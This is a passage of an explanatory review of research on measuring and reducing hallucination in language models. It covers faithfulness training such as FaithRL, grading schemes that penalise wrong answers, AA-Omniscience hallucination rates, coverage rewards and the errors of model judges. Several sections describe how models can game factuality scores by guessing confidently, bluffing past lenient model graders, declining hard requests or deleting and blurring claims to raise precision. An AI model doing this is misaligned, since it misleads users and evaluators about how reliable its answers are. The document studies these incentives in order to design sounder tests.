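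*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against a supplied passage. Its tests therefore measure whether small reasoning models stay faithful to a source, not whether they know facts about the world. On questions about news articles, a judging model rated 67.4% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as faithful to the passage. Only 6% of the reasoning traces contained no unfaithful sentence. That standard is strict, since a 30-sentence trace would meet it only about 6% of the time even if each sentence had an independent 91% chance of being faithful. When the team counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer, 39.1% of traces contained no unfaithful step.

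A false reasoning step can do harm even when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on false steps in reasoning that had still reached the right answer. The small model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. This figure overstates the usual risk, because the team generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

The training method FaithRL has two parts. In the first, when an automatic checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the system deletes that sentence and all the reasoning after it, and the model continues from what remains. Training then compares the original and new versions. If the original earns 0 and the new one earns 1, their shared opening gets the average reward of 0.5, the original ending is 0.5 below that average, and the new ending is 0.5 above it. In the second part, when the final answer is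 right, each faithful sentence earns 1 and each unfaithful one loses 1.

The table gives the small DeepSeek model's averages on five sets of questions. Accuracy measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2% |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |

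GRPO made more of the final answers faithful but lowered their accuracy, perhaps because a statement can agree with the passage without answering the question. Nie and colleagues also report that rewarding only the outcome made the reasoning less faithful. FaithRL improved both accuracy and faithfulness, with a much larger advantage in accuracy. The checker could identify false steps because the passage contained the evidence. Penalising false steps in a biography written from memory would require a reliable source for every claim, as rewarding factual answers does.

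### Why the results conflict

Whether a reasoning model hallucinates more than an ordinary one depends largely on what its developers rewarded after it had learned to reason, and less on how long it reasons. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ learned to reason mainly on problems where checking a step can lead to the right answer, and that training did little to discourage them from including doubtful facts. Meta's Llama model also reasoned at length, but its reward fell when it made unsupported claims.

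The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the task. It can help a model combine facts it knows, avoid a hasty answer or notice that a step contradicts a supplied passage. It helps much less with a long biography, because the model has to recall each detail separately and may never question most of them. With Kalai's birthday, more reasoning could at best help the model notice that it is guessing, and the model will admit this only if its training rewarded "I don't know" more than a random date.

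## Whether lower error rates come from correcting statements or from making fewer

The count of false statements falls by one whether a model replaces a wrong guess at Adam Kalai's birthday with the correct date or with "I don't know", although only the correct date answers the question.

### Deleting, replacing and declining

Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, 14 true and 6 false. One method deletes four false claims and, by mistake, two true ones. A second replaces four false claims with true ones. A third returns a refusal instead of a biography. To calculate recall, suppose a full biography would contain 25 facts and each true claim states one of them.

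| Method | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 14 | 6 | 70% | 56% | 62.2% |
| Delete | 12 | 2 | 86% | 48% | 61.5% |
| Replace | 18 | 2 | 90% | 72% | 80.0% |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% |

Deletion and replacement leave the same number of false claims, and their precision differs by only four points, but deletion loses two true claims while replacement gains four. F1 falls slightly after deletion and rises by 18 points after replacement. A score such as FActScore averages only over the requests a system answers, so a system can raise its average by declining the biographies it would have written worst.

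A method can also lower its error rate by making claims vaguer. Changing a false date for Kalai's birthday to "in the autumn" produces a true claim, and a scorer that counts claims gives it full credit. Huang notes this weakness in conformal factuality, which makes a draft less specific to meet a statistical guarantee of accuracy. The guarantee does not ensure that the remaining text is informative.

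Chain-of-Verification improved its lists of politicians mostly by deleting names, roughly ten false ones for every true one. VeriFY relied on abstention, which caused some loss of recall.

Whether a model can replace a false statement with a correct one depends partly on what it knows. Kim and colleagues asked two models each question in 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings, to separate errors that some version corrects from errors that none does. They then re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. The methods for reducing it worked far better on errors that some version had corrected. The other errors were the hardest to repair, even with outside knowledge. More wordings may still produce a right answer, so the test gives only an upper limit on how many facts the model cannot produce.

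### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the chance of being right is only 1 in 365, as with a random guess at a birthday.

Suppose two models correctly answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the other 400. The second guesses and gets 40 of them right. The second scores higher, 64% to 60%, even though it gave 360 false answers and the first gave none.

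Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The team therefore thinks adding more hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests still favour guessing.

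They propose a penalty for errors, which some school and university entrance exams have also used. Let a right answer score 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

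Earlier tests had also penalized wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions and to do so in the tests developers already care about. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by changing how often it answers. Otherwise the best policy depends on a number the model isn't given, so a model that answers rarely will score higher under some penalties and one that answers often will score higher under others. Examiners can test whether a model responds to the stated threshold by raising it and checking that errors fall.

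### Generating false statements and failing to recognise them

The grading argument explains why models still guess after later training. Kalai and colleagues' proof about pretraining links false statements to mistakes in sorting true statements from false ones, and its exact form shows when a model can avoid making false statements.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| standing for their sizes. Half the statements in the sorting test come from error-free training text, and half come at random from *E*. The model accepts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

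generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. It is small if the model is well calibrated at the threshold for accepting statements.

If the model accepts a tenth of the false statements when sorting valid statements from false ones, each of those has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. If it rejects valid statements that are common in the training text, it has given them too little probability, and when *δ* is small, most of the missing probability must go to false statements.

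A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, so every date falls below it and the model rejects them all. This is correct for the wrong dates, but the true date makes up half the test, so the model's sorting error rate is 50%. With *δ* at zero, the formula gives a generation error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

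The proof does not show that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) has a title that suggests this, but it concerns models whose probabilities fit their training text. The 2025 paper points out that a system with a fixed set of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Such a system avoids errors by making fewer statements. It would have a large *δ* because its probabilities would no longer match its training text.

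### Objections to the grading argument

Kalai and colleagues show that tests create an incentive to guess, but they do not train a model under different grading to see what changes. TruthRL provides some evidence on this. Rewarding only right answers almost eliminated abstention, and penalizing wrong answers restored it. But the experiment used small models and does not show how much public leaderboards influence the training of commercial ones.

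A penalty also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. It expects to gain 0.6 points per answer but loses 0.6 on average. Similarly, a model that is sure Afonso II's mother was Urraca will answer that question whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but they note that later training can weaken this match.

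The case for penalizing wrong answers is weaker in programming. Kalai and colleagues would add penalties to SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, but a developer can run a faulty repair, see it fail and discard it. Artificial Analysis, announcing a new test of factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that an attempt that may not work can be useful in coding, but that a model should never make up a fact.

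The theory is also too coarse for long answers because it counts any response containing a falsehood as an error. Both revised biographies in the example would still count as errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of error would be more natural here, and that a model can express doubt in many ways besides "I don't know".

### How a model can know more and have a higher hallucination rate

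Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that does penalise wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models must answer from memory, without tools. It reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
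- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which also include partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The denominator of the hallucination rate shrinks as a model learns more, which can produce odd comparisons. The example below uses two invented models, each asked 100 questions.

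| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 35 | 15/50 = 30% | 35 |
| B | 70 | 14 | 16 | 14/30 = 47% | 56 |

Model B gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate is much higher because the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. This is useful for studying caution, but it does not show how often a user will receive a false answer.

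This happened to a lesser extent with two Claude models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions for the newer model and 22 for the older one. The newer model therefore gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions, so their net scores were level even though its hallucination rate was nine points higher.

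A model that knows little can also have a low rate if it answers few questions. In an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This means it gave a wrong answer to only one in a hundred of the questions it did not get right. That caution is good, but the rate does not measure how many questions the model could answer.

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2. When the original test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, and all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

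Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version, 68%, and its net score implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Carbon therefore answers fewer questions correctly than Fable but abstains far more often. The better choice depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, Carbon scores about 59 − 5*c* and Fable about 68 − 22*c*, so Carbon is ahead when *c* is greater than about 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate than Carbon, 4%, but is not among the top three on net score.

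Artificial Analysis has also put a penalty into a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had urged. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's main index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Under these weights, Model A's results on the test contribute 8.5 points to its index score. If it guesses on ten of the questions it had declined and gets five right, its accuracy rises by five points but its contribution falls to 8.3. It would need to get seven right to raise its contribution. The rule therefore discourages low-confidence guesses, but a developer could not easily work out how confident the model should be before answering, because that threshold changes with the model's other answers.

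### Rewarding fuller answers

A model can avoid penalties on a long answer by leaving facts out. To discourage this, Meta's training reward included a term for the number of supported claims, but that term rewards a trivial fact as much as an essential one. *From Refuse to Richness* tests a reward for covering the points a particular question calls for.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed required and optional points for every question, and a third model merged the lists. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the fraction of required points it includes. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only if the answer includes every required point. An answer with four of five required points therefore scores 0.64, however many optional points it contains.

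The researchers trained two small models with different rewards. An answer counts as fully supported only if no sentence in it is unsupported or contradicted when checked against a supplied document or reliable knowledge. The table gives averages over four test sets.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
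| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Training that rewarded only whether claims were supported nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers and more than doubled DeepSeek's, but the answers became shorter and covered less. A shorter answer is more likely to be fully supported even if its individual claims are no more reliable. If every claim has the same independent chance of being supported, DeepSeek's results before training imply a chance of 92%. At that rate, cutting answers to 8.6 claims would by itself raise the share of fully supported answers to about 50%, almost the measured 51.2%.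 For Qwen, the same calculation gives 32%, which would account for about half the gain.

Adding coverage to the reward gave a different result. The DeepSeek model made 17.3 claims per answer and half of its answers were fully supported, so its individual claims must have become more reliable. This is some of the better evidence that training can reduce errors without simply shortening answers. But Qwen's support improved much less, and the researchers used the same kind of checklist for training and testing, so the models may partly have learned what the checklist writers tend to ask for.

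When the models wrote biographies without documents, almost none of their answers were fully supported under any of the rewards. The researchers attribute this to the models' lack of knowledge about the people, which a better reward does not supply.

### Effects on creativity

Training for support alone also made Qwen worse at creative writing. Its win rate against a fixed competitor, as scored by a judging model, fell from 20.8% to 10.8%. When training rewarded support, coverage and relevance together, the win rate rose to 29.2%.

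*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods for reducing hallucination that need no training make models less creative. It applies Chain-of-Verification, DoLa and retrieval to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. NeoCoder, a set of 199 programming problems, measures the share of techniques in a model's program that do not appear in about 30 human solutions. In CS4, models write stories that meet up to 39 requirements, and the test measures how rarely the text repeats short sequences of words.

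Chain-of-Verification generally raised these scores. On programming, two of the models gained 2% to 4%, and the smallest Llama model gained as much as 12.5%. On stories, the gains were about 2% to 8%. DoLa usually lowered the scores slightly, by at most about 8%. Retrieval made little difference on programming, perhaps because the system retrieved tutorials that did not fit the problems, and the team did not use it for stories. None of the methods had much effect on whether the models met the tasks' requirements.

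Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions lead a model to consider alternatives, while DoLa suppresses early layers that contribute to variety. In support of this, their classifiers predicted creative programs better from early layers than from later ones. But most of the differences are only a few per cent, and the measures are crude. NeoCoder's score for new techniques does not require the program to work, so an unusual mistake can count as creative. The study is a reason to test for side effects, but not to choose a fact-checking method by its effect on creativity.

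### How a judge's errors distort the score

Most of these measurements rely on a language model to judge which claims are true. Obeso and colleagues' judge caught 81% of false details and wrongly flagged 16% of sound ones. Applying those rates to the biography shows how much a judge's errors can change the result.

| Text | True precision | Precision according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 65% |
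| After deletion | 86% | 75% |
| After replacement | 90% | 78% |
| All 20 claims true | 100% | 84% |

The judge ranks the texts correctly but understates the gains, measuring 16 and 20 points as about 10 and 13. False alarms matter more as models improve. If only 2% of claims are false, about nine in ten of this judge's flags will be on true claims, and further improvements in the model will hardly change the score.

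A worse problem arises when the same judge guides the revision and scores it. Suppose a system deletes every claim the judge flags. On average it removes 4.9 of the 6 false claims and 2.2 of the 14 true ones. If the judge gives the remaining claims the same verdicts as before, precision appears to be 100%, but it is really about 91%. Precision also doesn't account for the true claims that were deleted.

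Language models used as graders can also favour confident wording. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests, four of which use a language model for grading, and warn that it may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct. An answer of "I don't know" can't gain a point this way.

Hallucination detectors have a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that they flag hedged answers more often than confident false ones, so a detector can score well by finding mistakes the reader has already been warned about. In a survey of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, 23 said that papers should separate the two, but only four said they had done so.

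People can catch errors that a fixed answer key misses. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes putting the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and marking the answers by hand. The chatbots were often accurate, but some presented old figures as current or gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied to all four. A judge that only looks for a matching name or number could pass such answers. Because the project used only 22 questions, it is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

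### What a convincing test would report

A test can show that a method corrects hallucinations only if it records what happens to each claim. In the biography, deletion removes 67% of the false claims but corrects none, and it also loses 14% of the true ones. Replacement corrects 67% of the false claims and loses no true ones. Few studies publish such figures, although Prasad and colleagues counted corrected and retracted claims separately. A full account would also count false claims replaced with other false claims, true claims made false, and new claims added.

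Those counts need several other measurements alongside them:

- Recall against a list of facts that the researchers fix before they see the revised answers, with a separate count of vague replacements. Averages should include the requests that the model declines.
- For short questions, the numbers of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalty. Results at several stated thresholds would show whether the model's caution responds to the cost of an error.
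- Truth and faithfulness to a source as separate scores. Huang gives the case of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Repeating that name is faithful to the passage but false today, and giving the new name is true but unsupported by it.
- Separate results for reasoning errors and for false statements about the world. For the latter, about ten rewordings of each question would usually be enough to show whether the model could produce the right fact without outside help.
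- The judge's rates of missed errors and false alarms, from a human check of both original and revised answers. The judge should not be the one that guided the revision or the training.
- The score of an equally well-prompted first answer that has the same sources and computing budget, together with any change in helpfulness or in tasks that have nothing to do with facts.
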